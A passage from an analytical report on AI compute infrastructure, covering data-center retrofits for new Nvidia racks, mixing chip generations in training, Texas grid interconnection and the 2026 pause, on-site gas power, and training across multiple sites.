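A Kyber rack can't take AC power, but the building around it can keep its AC system. A power rack, a cabinet in the same row, converts the AC to 800-volt DC and holds backup batteries. According to NVIDIA's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture*, this requires no changes to the building's electrical system. NVIDIA also plans to offer a larger unit in 2027 that can supply up to 2 MW to a row, enough for three Kyber racks. Designs that convert power for an entire hall are meant for new buildings, and StorageReview gives 2029 as the target for the version that connects directly to medium-voltage lines.

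The Russian report, by contrast, calls refitting existing sites for 600 kW racks practically impossible. It gives no engineering argument, and the claim seems too pessimistic for a recent liquid-cooled building. NVIDIA has an interest in assuring owners that their buildings can take its next product, but Bontigui and colleagues also expect the first Kyber racks to go into AC buildings with power racks. Nobody has yet shown that this setup works on a large campus.

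### What a retrofit replaces and costs

The electrical part of a retrofit is cheap compared with the chips if the building already has liquid cooling. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that it adds $400,000 to $500,000 per megawatt, nearly all of it for the power racks. The existing transformers, switchgear and backup supplies stay in place. At $500,000 per megawatt, converting all 824 MW of OpenAI's Abilene campus would cost about $410 million, a little over 1% of the campus's estimated cost. Larger pipes and lost computing time would add to that.

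Bisnow's *AI Is Making Older Data Centers Obsolete, Yet Upgrades Are Rare* reports that converting an old air-cooled hall requires redesigning the whole electrical system, installing new plumbing throughout, and often strengthening the structure. Average rack power rose from 5.6 to 8.4 kW between 2017 and 2020, so a hall from that period would need well over ten times its design power at each position to hold a GB200 rack. Ferguson says that refitting even a five- or six-year-old air-cooled hall is "super expensive", and that doing the work while customers are still in the hall is "not going to happen".

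Neither Bisnow article gives a price per megawatt, and most of the people quoted sell equipment or advice to builders. One of them, Sam Prudhomme of the equipment maker Accelevation, argues that a new campus is cheaper than a retrofit partly because investors are so eager to fund new construction. He expects retrofits to become attractive once building gets much harder. If he is right, companies currently prefer new buildings because funding is easy to get as well as for engineering reasons.

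Installation takes months even when the building is ready. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote* reports Nvidia's claim that a new preassembled system, due in early 2027, can cut deployment at a prepared site from six months to as little as 14 days. If an owner shuts down a Blackwell hall for six months to install Rubin, the 2.2-fold gain per watt makes up for the lost output fairly quickly, by 11 months after the shutdown begins. But the owner has to find somewhere else to run the Blackwell chips or give up their income. A new building lets the owner keep both generations running, and given how much old chips rented for in 2026, this may be a stronger reason to build than any difficulty with pipes or cables.

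### Microsoft's reason for spreading out construction

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has given the clearest public statement that chip generations influence how much a company builds at once. He made it in a November 2025 interview, *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis. Dylan Patel asked why Microsoft had, in the second half of 2024, given up sites it was going to lease. SemiAnalysis estimated that Microsoft's expected 2028 capacity had fallen from 12 or 13 GW to about 9.5 GW.

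Nadella said he "didn't want to get stuck with massive scale of one generation." He did not want to build many gigawatts that suited only one family of chips, because the power per rack and per row and the cooling would be very different by the time of Rubin and Rubin Ultra. He also said Nvidia had sped up its releases, and he wanted to avoid four or five years of depreciation on a single generation. He prefers to add some capacity with every generation, which produces a balanced fleet after five years.

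Nadella had other reasons for the pause. Microsoft needed data centers in places such as Europe and India, partly because of laws on where data may be stored. It also wanted capacity that could run many kinds of work for many customers, and he did not want the company to become the host for one AI lab. Since he was defending a pause that had let Oracle take a lot of business, it is hard to tell how much the engineering mattered at the time. Microsoft was also renting capacity from several smaller cloud companies by then, so it still wanted more chips than its own buildings could supply.

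His argument is more about when to build than where. A company could follow it by putting up one building a year on the same campus, each designed for that year's chips.

### Why old and new chips don't simply add up

Even if new chips fit in an old building, connecting them to the chips already there may do little to speed up a training run. In synchronous training, the usual method, faster chips must wait for the slowest ones at every step, so the gain depends on how the lab divides each batch of examples among the chips.

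Suppose 1,000 old chips each process one example per second and 1,000 new chips each process two. A batch has 6,000 examples, and the time the chips need to combine their results after each step is negligible.

| Chips in the run | Examples per old chip | Examples per new chip | Time per step | Examples per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chips only | – | 6 | 3 seconds | 2,000 |
| Both, equal shares | 3 | 3 | 3 seconds | 2,000 |
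| Both, shares in proportion to speed | 2 | 4 | 2 seconds | 3,000 |

If the lab splits the work equally, the new chips finish in 1.5 seconds and then wait 1.5 seconds for the old ones, so the run is no faster with the thousand old chips than without them. When the lab divides the work in proportion to speed, both groups finish together and the run processes the full 3,000 examples per second.

The gap between Blackwell and Rubin is wider. A Rubin chip does 3.5 times as much dense FP8 arithmetic as a GB200 chip. Compared with using 1,000 Rubin chips alone, adding 1,000 GB200 chips would make a run 43% slower if every chip got an equal share of the work, and 29% faster if the work were divided perfectly. That 29% is the most a lab could gain from mixing equal numbers of the two, and it would have to weigh that gain against the extra engineering and other uses for the GB200 chips.

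The right split of work also depends on the number format. In BF16 a Rubin chip is only 1.6 times as fast, so a split that balances FP8 work would overload the Rubin chips. Large runs often use different formats in different parts of the model, so engineers would have to measure each chip's overall speed on their own model. An H100 also has no FP4 arithmetic, so a run that used FP4 on newer chips would need a different method on the H100s, with different rounding errors.

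Memory may also make it hard to use both generations together. A Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, about one and a half times as much as a GB200 chip. The small increase isn't a problem if each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model, because a fast group can process its larger share of the work in small pieces. But if the lab splits one copy across both generations, giving each Rubin chip 3.5 times as many of the model's layers as each GB200 chip would take roughly 3.5 times the memory.

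The network adds a similar constraint, because a step can't finish until results have crossed the slowest link. A few old connections can therefore hold up new chips. Software that divides a model among 72 closely linked Blackwell chips needs a different arrangement for H100 servers, where only eight chips share the fastest links. Cable lengths are also limited, so NVIDIA's *White Space Infrastructure*, a guide for an earlier type of cluster, tells operators to reserve adjacent floor space for expansion. A cluster with no free space beside it is hard to enlarge, even if the building has power elsewhere.

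This mainly affects the largest training runs, for which labs most want a big cluster. It matters little for inference, or when a lab runs separate experiments on each generation of chips.

### Memory and the size of the model

Nvidia could avoid many of these building problems by spreading its chips over more racks. It packs them together because it wants as many chips as possible in one scale-up domain, and copper links are fast only over short distances. Bontigui and colleagues cite an estimate that the network between racks is about eight times slower than the links within a rack.

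This matters most when serving mixture-of-experts models. Different chips hold different parts of the model, called experts, and each token passes through several experts. If the experts are all in one rack, the traffic between chips stays on the fast links. A domain's total memory therefore roughly limits how large a model it can serve without using the slower network.

Suppose a lab stores each of the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, in four bits, or half a byte. If the parameters use half the domain's memory and data about users' conversations uses the rest, the number of parameters that fit, in trillions, equals the domain's memory in terabytes (TB). An eight-chip H100 server with 0.64 TB can hold about 0.64 trillion parameters, a GB200 rack with about 14 TB can hold about 14 trillion, and a Rubin rack with 20.7 TB can hold about 21 trillion.

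Larger models can run across several racks, with each rack handling some of the layers, but every token then has to pass through the racks in turn. NVIDIA lists 288 GB of memory and a reading speed of 19.2 TB per second for each Rubin chip, so a chip needs 7.5 milliseconds to read half its memory. In a busy system, nearly all the experts are in use, so each rack reads almost all its parameters at every step. Even without network delay, a model that filled half the memory of four racks would take at least 30 milliseconds per token, giving each user at most 33 tokens per second. Techniques that guess several tokens ahead and check them together can double or triple this speed.

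These are rough limits, and engineers have already worked around similar ones. The Chinese lab DeepSeek described serving its V3 model from units of 320 chips in 40 ordinary eight-chip servers, with the model's experts spread across all of them. A small scale-up domain makes serving a large model harder but not impossible. Google's latest TPUs can form domains of thousands of chips across many racks, so a large domain does not require a 600 kW rack.

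Labs may also have too little training compute or data to make models that fill the newest racks. In that case the larger domain would mainly make responses faster or cheaper. The extra speed matters less when an AI system works on a long task in the background than when a person is waiting for an answer. But for a lab whose main product is a very large, fast model, eight-chip Rubin servers in an old hall are a poor substitute for full racks.

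### Old sites that took new chips

Companies in a hurry have put new chips in places that weren't designed for them. When the AI boom began, Meta had valuable rights to electricity in New Albany, Ohio. According to The Information, a team of Meta engineers replaced racks of ordinary processors with GPUs in five of the company's traditional data centers, creating one large cluster. Meta said this took "a matter of months". It also put chips and cooling equipment in tents on land it already had in New Albany.

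This shows that converting old halls can be much faster than building a new site, at least for a company that owns the halls and can move its other work elsewhere. The Information doesn't say which GPUs Meta installed in them, and air-cooled ones would have been far easier to install than liquid-cooled racks. Jay Brummett, a consultant quoted in Bisnow's article on developers, says partial retrofits rarely make sense except for the largest companies when they value time over cost, a description that fits Meta well. The tents also suggest that a conventional building is less essential than it seems, since Meta needed the land and its electricity most.

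Colossus 1 in Memphis is another exception. It holds both Hopper chips (H100 and H200) and Blackwell chips (GB200), although the mixture reportedly made it less suitable for the largest training runs.

Most large campuses avoid the problem by housing each generation of chips in its own building, as Amazon appears to be doing at New Carlisle. In Atlanta, Microsoft is putting up another Fairwater building near the first and will connect the two with a very fast network. Ferguson suggested that owners of old halls build on "a fresh piece of land next door". They would need a new building but could stay at the same site if it can get enough electricity.

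## How does electricity limit where and when clusters are built?

A new building at an existing site needs more electricity, and getting it can take longer than constructing the building. The United States probably has enough power stations for the AI data centers due to open in the next year or two. Developers wait mostly because the lines and substations around a site can't carry another gigawatt, or because they lack the equipment to generate power on their own land.

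### Generation, connection and equipment

Warnings that AI will run out of power are usually about a country's total generation. That total would limit AI data centers in a European country far more than in the US. Epoch AI expected in late 2025 that American AI data centers would need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of generation in the US and 2.5% in China, but about 25% in Japan, 50% in France and 90% in the UK.

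Electricity may also become a constraint in the US by 2030. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) extrapolates the current trend to 100 GW of US AI demand by the end of the decade. All US industry used an average of 120 GW in 2025. *AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026) uses a lower projection of 50 GW by 2030, but points out that another five years of growth at the same rate would require 500 GW. The 500 GW figure is an illustration of that growth rate more than a forecast.

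Some regional grids already have less spare capacity than the country as a whole. PJM, which runs the grid in an area between Chicago, New Jersey and North Carolina, could not buy enough future generating capacity in 2025 to meet projected demand, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026). The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which supplies about 90% of the state's electricity, forecasts a shortage in summer 2028. But grids have to meet the highest demand of the year, so much of their equipment is idle the rest of the time. In 2024, 42% of ERCOT's capacity went unused half the time.

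Delivering enough electricity to one large site is a separate problem from generating it. The Abilene site needs about as much electricity as the people of Seattle, and spare power stations elsewhere in Texas don't help if the lines into the area are full. In Live Science's *What's the biggest bottleneck to building better AI?*, Sampsa Samila of IESE Business School in Barcelona says the shortage is of reliable capacity "at the right place and the right time".

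Finally, every site needs transformers and switchgear to bring the voltage down, and a site that makes its own power also needs turbines or fuel cells. A developer who can't get a grid connection can buy generators instead, but has to wait for them to arrive.

### From request to energization

The process in Texas is better documented, partly because the state has been rewriting it. The developer of a 1 GW data center first sends a request to the local utility. A 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, requires applicants to prove that they control the site and to disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in Texas (Kern 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). They must also pay for most of the grid upgrades they need and agree to be disconnected in an emergency.

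ERCOT planned to examine large loads in groups, starting with a study called Batch Zero. Most applicants had to put up security of $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). That is $50 million for a gigawatt, which is tiny compared with the roughly $38 billion that a gigawatt of IT power costs on Epoch AI's estimates for Abilene, but a bigger obstacle for a speculator with ten requests and no customers. Under draft rules described in National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026), a developer who withdraws would pay the utility's costs and get back only 20% of the remaining security.

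In the study, engineers add the new load to a computer model of the grid at peak demand and look for lines or transformers that would overload. They estimate the cost of fixing these, and the developer decides whether to continue. If another project drops out, the engineers may have to redo the calculation, because they had counted on upgrades that nobody will now build. Works in Progress describes a 242 MW wind farm whose upgrade bill rose from $33.5 million to $99 million after it was operating. Studying projects in groups reduces this problem, because one withdrawal changes the result less.

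Next, the developer signs a connection agreement. Texas regulators proposed a standard contract on 5 November 2026, and comments are due by 14 December. According to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, the contract would make the customer pay the full cost of its connection facilities and would base a minimum bill on the peak demand in the contract. ERCOT could also reassign capacity in some circumstances. These terms would make it expensive to reserve a gigawatt and leave it unused.

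The utility then builds the upgrades. Building a substation beside an existing line is a much smaller job than building a new line. ITPro's *AI data center growth stymied by power constraints* cites an estimate by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that major transmission additions are five to ten years away. Once the equipment is installed, ERCOT has to approve energization, which is when a large load first draws power.

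Waits for a grid connection are much better documented for power plants than for data centers, which go through a separate queue. The median power plant waited less than 20 months in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. For connection agreements signed in 2023, the median time from request to agreement alone was 34 months. Works in Progress calls ERCOT the fastest US grid at connecting plants and PJM the slowest, with many gigawatts of renewable projects waiting five years or more in PJM. ERCOT is faster largely because it lets plants connect before all the grid upgrades are finished, provided they shut down when the lines are full.

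These figures are only a rough guide to the wait for a data center. One to three years seems plausible for a well-prepared project in Texas under normal conditions, and longer for a PJM project that depends on a new transmission line. In December 2025, the federal government also cleared the way for technology companies to connect data centers directly to power plants, which avoids some of the public network (AP News, 2025).

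### How much of the queue is real?

Requests to connect to the Texas grid have grown far faster than anyone could build. ERCOT had 143.5 GW of requests from data centers in October 2025. By August 2026 it had 474 GW from large users, about 90% of it for data centers. The state's record electricity demand, set that July, is 91 GW (Casper, 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*).

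Most of these projects will not be built. ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) warns that queue figures overstate the real need because developers file requests before they have customers, or file requests for the same data center in several places. Thomas Gleeson, the chairman of the Texas utility commission, has said that "a lot of that load will not actually come here." *Data Centers Can Lower Your Electric Bill*, an article by the advocacy group Life:Powered that favors more construction, cites the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield's count of only 3.4 GW of data centers operating in Texas, with 4.7 GW under construction and nearly 29 GW planned.

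In September ERCOT sorted the requests it had received for Batch Zero.

| ERCOT's category | Projects | Requested power |
|---|---|---|
| Base load (conditionally accepted) | 204 | 66.4 GW |
| Studied load | 158 | 127.9 GW |
| Excluded from Batch Zero | 373 | 302.2 GW |

The three rows total more than the queue's 474 GW but fewer than half of its 1,800 projects, so the two counts evidently cover different things. Even so, the top category alone equals almost three quarters of the state's record demand. Speculative projects therefore make up much of the queue, but it also contains many serious ones.

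### What a delay does to the choice of chip

A developer's request for megawatts does not depend on which chips will use them. If the grid connection comes late, the site can open with newer chips than planned, provided the developer has not already bought the older ones and the building suits the new racks.

The table below compares a delayed 1 GW site, originally due to open at the end of 2026, with an identical site that opened on time and kept its Blackwell chips. The last column gives the time from the original opening date until the delayed site has done as much total computing as the on-time site.

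| Power arrives | Likely chip | Compute per watt (Blackwell = 1) | Late site catches up after |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Blackwell | 1 | – |
| End of 2027 | Rubin | 2.2 | 22 months |
| End of 2028 | Rubin, or Rubin Ultra if it is available | 2.2 with Rubin | 44 months |
| End of 2029 | Rubin Ultra or Feynman | about 2.7, from the trend | 57 months |

Nvidia's later chips have no reliable specifications yet, so the last row uses a trend from Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, which estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year. That compounds to a factor of 2.7 over three years.

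Large-scale deployments of new Nvidia generations have come about two years apart, so a site delayed by one year may get chips from the next generation or from the same one. A one-year delay from the end of 2026 sets the site back little in the long run, because Rubin arrives during that year. A second year of delay may bring no better chip, and it doubles the time the site needs to catch up. With a three-year delay, the site needs almost five years to catch up, which is nearly as long as the accounting life of the chips.

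None of this helps a lab that needs compute for a model it wants to release next year, or one that already has Blackwell racks in a warehouse. These labs look for ways to get power without relying on the grid.

### Gas turbines and the Memphis case

Natural gas is the usual choice for on-site power because gas plants run all day and are fairly quick to build. Diesel generators are common as backup, but US law imposes heavy permitting requirements on any facility that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year. Epoch AI notes that gigawatt-scale diesel generators could reach that threshold within hours.

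SpaceXAI, then called xAI, used gas turbines to save time at Colossus 1, which it built in a former appliance factory in Memphis. When the site came online in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid. The first phase needed about 140 MW for 100,000 chips, so the grid connection alone would have run fewer than 6,000 of them. xAI brought in turbines, eventually 422 MW of them, instead of waiting for the utility to upgrade the connection, and got the first phase running in 122 days. Epoch AI reports that the company had been told to expect two years. xAI planned to switch to grid power after the upgrade and keep the turbines for emergencies.

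The turbines were clearly the right choice for xAI. Blackwell was not yet shipping at the time, and if xAI had waited even a year for it, it would have lost its place among the companies with the largest training clusters. xAI was able to buy Blackwell chips for Colossus 2 anyway.

Gas turbines emit nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease, and the ones in Memphis reportedly lacked pollution controls. Ostrovsky cites a 2025 analysis, done for *TIME* by University of Tennessee researchers, that found levels of the gas spiked in nearby neighborhoods after the turbines were installed.

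According to Epoch AI, xAI may have deployed turbines before it had permits. The company treated them as temporary equipment that did not need permits. In June 2025, lawyers for the NAACP, a civil-rights organization, gave notice that they would sue, and the next month the county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines. MishTalk's *AI Data Centers Build Their Own Power Plants*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that SpaceXAI has nonetheless used turbines at Colossus 2 too.

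Other developers may find the method harder to copy. The few makers of large gas turbines have orders booked years ahead, and local resistance has grown. As of May 2026, at least 18 state bills and 86 local moratoriums on data centers had been proposed in the US. A permanent plant also takes longer to set up than rented turbines. Microsoft's building in Abilene, which will have its own power plant, is due to get electricity about fifteen months after the lease.

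Cost is a smaller obstacle. According to Works in Progress, grid power is cheaper on average than on-site generation, and more reliable. But if we assume, for illustration, that a gas plant costs $2.5 million per megawatt, a 1.25 GW plant would cost about $3.1 billion, or 8% of the cost of the data center itself. A plant of that size could power 1 GW of computing hardware and its cooling.

### Fuel cells, batteries and agreements to use less

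Fuel cells make electricity from natural gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it, so they produce much less nitrogen dioxide and face fewer objections over air quality. Equinix, which rents space to many customers, uses them in more than a dozen ordinary data centers, but a gigawatt campus would need a far larger installation. A 2026 survey by Bloom Energy, which sells fuel cells, found that over 60% of developers planned to source their own power if the grid was unavailable. Bloom profits if people believe this, but Works in Progress gives a similar share, 62%, for data centers considering off-grid power.

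Batteries run down after a few hours, so they can't replace a power station. Developers use them to support on-site generators and, as Latitude Media reports, to get a grid connection sooner. Getting a connection sooner this way depends on the grid being short of power only rarely.

A Duke University study, summarized by Mother Jones (2025), found that existing US power plants could supply nearly 100 GW of additional demand if new loads cut their annual electricity use by 0.5%, at the times when the grid is most strained. A 0.25% cut would allow 76 GW. For a site running at full load, a 0.5% cut equals 44 hours of electricity use a year, and the average interruption would last less than three hours. A 1 GW site would need about 3 GWh of batteries to get through a three-hour interruption without slowing its chips.

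A data center that switched off when required would lose half a percent of its output each year, while a site that waits a year for a full connection loses that whole year of compute. The national total of spare generation is of limited use to an individual developer because it does not show that the wires into a particular site can carry another gigawatt. Training runs also need steady power, and a pause stops every chip in the run at once. Ostrovsky remarks that data centers would already be switching off in this way if it were easy.

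In Texas, Senate Bill 6 requires data centers to accept being disconnected in an emergency as a condition of connecting to the grid. According to the University of Houston, utilities also increasingly require the largest data-center companies to bring their own power, or strong contracts for it, before they can connect.

### Sites that already have power lines

A former factory or cryptocurrency mine may come with a substation and a power line that would take years to obtain today. The largest example is OpenAI's lease in Pike County, Ohio, where the power infrastructure left from a uranium plant should supply most of the first 800 MW, but those 800 MW are only a tenth of the project.

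Developers first planned the Abilene site for cryptocurrency miners, who, like AI labs, want a lot of electricity at one spot with few neighbors. A miner's electrical connection can be worth more than its buildings, which rarely have the liquid cooling that current racks need. But former industrial sites don't always have enough power, as the 8 MW in Memphis shows. The number of such sites is also limited, and nearly all of them have too little power for a lab that wants several gigawatts in one place.

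### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center seeking to connect to the ERCOT grid. No more data centers could connect until the audit was finished. ERCOT put Batch Zero on hold the same day, four days before it was due to tell utilities how it had classified each project. On 21 September, Abbott extended the pause to permits from the state's environmental agency.

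| | Grid connections | Environmental permits |
|---|---|---|
| Began | 3 August 2026 | 21 September 2026 |
| What stopped | Batch Zero, and approvals to energize data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more | air and other permits for data centers |
| Position in early December 2026 | no public sign that it has ended | ended by 16 November |

The audit covered financing and tax breaks, ownership, electricity and water use, on-site power plants, and measures against noise and traffic, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). It applied to data centers of every kind and size in ERCOT's queue. Lawyers writing in National Law Review thought projects might be exempt if they were in one of the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region, or if they generated all their own power and never connected to its grid.

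The permit pause largely closed the second exemption for eight weeks, because a developer who wanted to avoid the grid by burning gas needed an air permit and the state was not supposed to issue one. Kern cites two campaign groups, who reported that the environmental agency had mailed preliminary approvals for three gas projects within days of the order, but Abbott's press secretary said the state had approved no permits. The first permit after the pause appears to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion data center at Starbase.

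When permitting restarted, ERCOT had finished gathering information on the effects on communities but had not completed the audit. Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* nevertheless reported the environmental agency's understanding that the audit was complete. On 3 December, KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reported that ERCOT still planned to complete the audit by 10 December and present it to the utility commission on 17 December. By the time of that report, 95% of the projects had responded, but only six out of more than 400 were willing to publish their answers.

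A positive audit might not settle the matter. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November and takes office on 19 January 2027, has promised her own moratorium until lawmakers pass stricter rules.

The pause could affect sites where construction is well advanced. If either of the last two OpenAI buildings in Abilene still needed ERCOT's approval in August, it could be finished but have no power, which a satellite image would not show. OpenAI's site in Shackelford County, due to open in January 2027, faces the same risk unless it already had approval or generates its own power.

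### Is electricity the scarcest input?

Heads of AI companies have said for years that electricity limits the building of clusters. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta would build bigger clusters if it could get the energy, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang expects every future data center to be "power-limited". In autumn 2025 Microsoft's Satya Nadella said that he had chips he could not plug in because he was short of buildings ready to receive them. This is the most concrete evidence for an electricity limit, since a company has little reason to falsely claim that its chips are idle. But a finished building also needs cooling and construction workers, so his statement does not show that electricity in particular was the constraint.

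Epoch AI, by contrast, argued in a December 2025 newsletter, listed in *AI energy use*, that power is "less of a bottleneck than you think". The main reason, according to Ostrovsky, is that electricity costs little compared with the chips, so a company that can afford the hardware can probably also afford to get power for it.

Epoch AI's cost model for a 1 GW data center lets one check this. The model puts the total cost at $8.5 billion a year. The site runs at 71% of its capacity on average, uses 14% more electricity than the computers alone, and pays 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour:

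1,000,000 kW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 ≈ $590 million a year

Electricity is 7% of the total cost of running the data center, so doubling its price would raise that total by 7%. At half the market rents of autumn 2026, 1 GW of Blackwell chips could earn roughly $12 billion a year. A developer could therefore pay double for a year's electricity and still come out ahead if the site opened three weeks sooner.

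The arithmetic is more persuasive about what labs are willing to pay for power than about what they will get. One lab can outbid another for a turbine already on the production schedule, but then the other buyer has to wait. Total supply grows when factories expand and utilities finish new lines, and both take years. High prices also did not help developers in Texas whose grid connections the governor had paused. Epoch AI's argument is strongest over several years, while the companies' warnings fit a single year better.

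The record so far favors Epoch AI's view. Epoch AI found that the IT power of the largest data center had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which would be hard to explain if electricity had imposed a firm ceiling, though growth might have been faster with more power. Epoch AI's estimate of about 30 GW for AI worldwide at the end of 2025 doesn't show whether power kept up with chips. Epoch AI explains that it multiplies the number of chips sold by the power each would need, so the estimate would be the same if a third of them had not yet been installed.

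The rise in H100 rental prices during 2026 suggests that new chips are scarce as well as electricity. If only electricity were scarce, owners would have replaced their H100s with Blackwell chips. The evidence isn't conclusive, because many H100s are in air-cooled halls that can't take Blackwell racks without a costly conversion.

A chip shortage can result from a memory shortage, since every accelerator is packaged with memory. SK hynix, a leading supplier of this memory, said in October 2025 that customers had already claimed its entire 2026 output. More electricity would not have increased the number of chips that could be made with that supply.

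The remaining possible limit on growth is money. Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. In August, after a case study of Anthropic, it still judged financing unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth at the frontier. That may be true of Anthropic but not of a cloud company such as Oracle, whose lenders reportedly balked at the Abilene expansion.

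A data-center site with power also needs a customer. The startup Fermi planned one of the country's largest gas-fired power projects for an AI campus in Texas. Its shares fell 34% in a day in December 2025 when a prospective tenant ended a $150 million agreement to help pay for construction.

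## Can several sites train one model?

A company with its own fast fiber between sites can probably train one model across them. If so, it loses little by putting its next building wherever it can get power. Otherwise, its largest site limits its largest training run, and space beside an existing cluster is worth paying extra for. Calculations suggest that joining distant sites is practical, but no lab has published enough detail about a frontier-scale run across them to show how well it worked.

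### What has to travel between sites

The simplest way to share a run is data-parallel training, in which every site holds a complete copy of the model and works on its own part of each batch. One step goes as follows:

1. Each site runs its examples through the model and measures the errors.
2. Working backward through the layers, it computes the gradients, one number per parameter, which give the direction and size of the correction.
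3. The sites exchange their gradients and average them.
4. Every site applies the same average, so the copies stay identical.

Only the third stage uses the link between sites. The amount of data sent over the link depends on the number of parameters, not the batch size. If each site processes more examples per step, the chips compute for longer between exchanges, so the link can be slower.

Chips within a site also split individual layers and experts among themselves, so they exchange data many times during a training step, and even small delays add up. Microsoft therefore built its Fairwater data center in Atlanta on two floors to shorten the cables. It could still put the data center far from its sister site in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles away according to GeekWire.

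The time for one exchange is

exchange time = travel delay + data ÷ bandwidth

A signal in optical fiber takes about 5 microseconds per kilometer, so 700 miles adds about 6 milliseconds each way. For a large model, sending the data between sites can take seconds. When it does, halving the bandwidth would nearly double the exchange time, adding far more delay than doubling the distance would.

### How fast the link has to be

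Suppose two sites train a model with 80 trillion parameters and send each gradient as one byte, or eight bits. That makes 80 terabytes, or 640 trillion bits, per step. One published estimate uses this figure for a very large model trained on 2 GW of Rubin chips in 2028, with a step of about 2.7 seconds. If the link can transmit throughout the step, it needs

640 terabits ÷ 2.7 seconds ≈ 237 terabits per second (Tbps)

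in each direction. The table shows how this changes with the length of the step and the number of bits per gradient.

| Bits per gradient | 2.7-second step | 10-second step | 30-second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 474 Tbps | 128 Tbps | 43 Tbps |
| 8 | 237 Tbps | 64 Tbps | 21 Tbps |
| 4 | 119 Tbps | 32 Tbps | 11 Tbps |

A company with its own cables can reach these speeds, which are far beyond an ordinary internet connection. A pair of optical fibers can carry about 51 Tbps, so the central case needs five pairs, and a standard cable contains 144. Adding sites raises the requirement only moderately. In the usual averaging method, each of n sites sends 2(n − 1)/n times the size of the gradients. This multiple is 1 for two sites and 1.75 for eight.

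A lab can't lengthen the step at will, because a longer step means a larger batch. Beyond a point called the critical batch size, extra examples hardly improve the correction, and the lab wastes most of the additional computing.

### Hiding the exchange behind computation

The table assumes that chips keep working while the gradients travel. Ordinary training partly allows this without changing the result, because the gradients for the model's last layers are ready first and a site can send them while it computes the rest. But if the backward pass takes two thirds of a 2.7-second step, the sites have only 1.8 seconds to exchange everything, and the required speed rises from 237 to 356 Tbps. Sites that process their share of the batch in many small pieces have even less time, because the gradients are complete only during the last piece.

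A site can avoid waiting for the exchange at all by starting the next step immediately and applying the averaged gradients when they arrive. By then the gradients are stale, because they were computed for a slightly older version of the model, and this can make training less effective.

Without any overlap, the 640 terabits have to cross in 0.135 seconds to keep the exchange from lengthening each step by more than 5%. That requires a link speed of about 4,700 Tbps, 20 times the speed needed with full overlap.

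### A 10 GW run across 23 sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, published in October 2025, analyzes a design without overlap. The design places data centers beside 23 gas power plants in the eastern US, each with roughly 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and connects the data centers in a ring.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Length of the fiber ring | 4,800 km |
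| Hardware | about 51,000 GB200 racks |
| Model | 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for each token |
| Training data | 2,000 trillion tokens |
| Batch | 1.1 billion tokens |
| Time per step | 4.8 seconds |
| Length of run | 100 days at 30% utilization |
| Total compute | 5 × 10²⁸ operations, 100 times Grok 4 |

At 16 bits each, the gradients come to about 1,150 terabits. Sending them over links of 6,000 terabits per second takes about 190 milliseconds, and the travel delay around the ring adds 24 milliseconds. The total is less than 5% of the time for a step, so the exchange would add at most five days to the 100-day run.

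Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, about $290 million for laying fiber and $120 million for switches. That is less than 1% of the $90 billion needed to build the data centers, which doesn't include another $150 billion for the racks. Even if the network cost ten times as much, it would add less than 2% to the total.

The batch size is the weakest assumption. Epoch AI extrapolated it from smaller experiments, and it is 17 times the largest batch DeepSeek used for V3. With DeepSeek's batch of 63 million tokens, a step on the same hardware would last about 0.27 seconds, and the exchange would make the run some 80% longer. Extra bandwidth alone could not bring the slowdown under 5%, because that would allow 14 milliseconds per step for the exchange, and the travel delay is 24. Distance therefore matters if steps have to be short, unless the lab can run the exchange while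 the chips keep computing.

This run would also need a lot of data. Epoch AI estimated in a 2024 study that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, a quarter of what the run would use. Epoch AI chose pure pretraining (initial training on a very large body of text) as a worst case, and expects much of such a cluster's compute to go to work that needs less communication.

### Communicating less often

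Google DeepMind introduced the best-known alternative, DiLoCo, in 2023. Each site starts from the same model and trains alone for H steps. The sites then compare where they ended up:

average change = mean over all sites of (parameters at the start − parameters after H steps)

A second optimizer applies this average to the starting model, using momentum from earlier rounds, and every site continues from the result. If H is 100, the sites exchange data a hundredth as often. However, their copies of the model drift apart between exchanges.

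The original method reduces total traffic but still sends everything in one burst. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) divides the model into fragments and exchanges them at different steps, which spreads out the traffic. It also lets sites keep training for a few steps while a fragment is on its way.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google, April 2026) goes further by letting each group of chips, called a learner, train at its own pace. Each learner sends fragments to a central program, which averages whatever has arrived without waiting for slow or broken learners. The learners can use different generations of chips.

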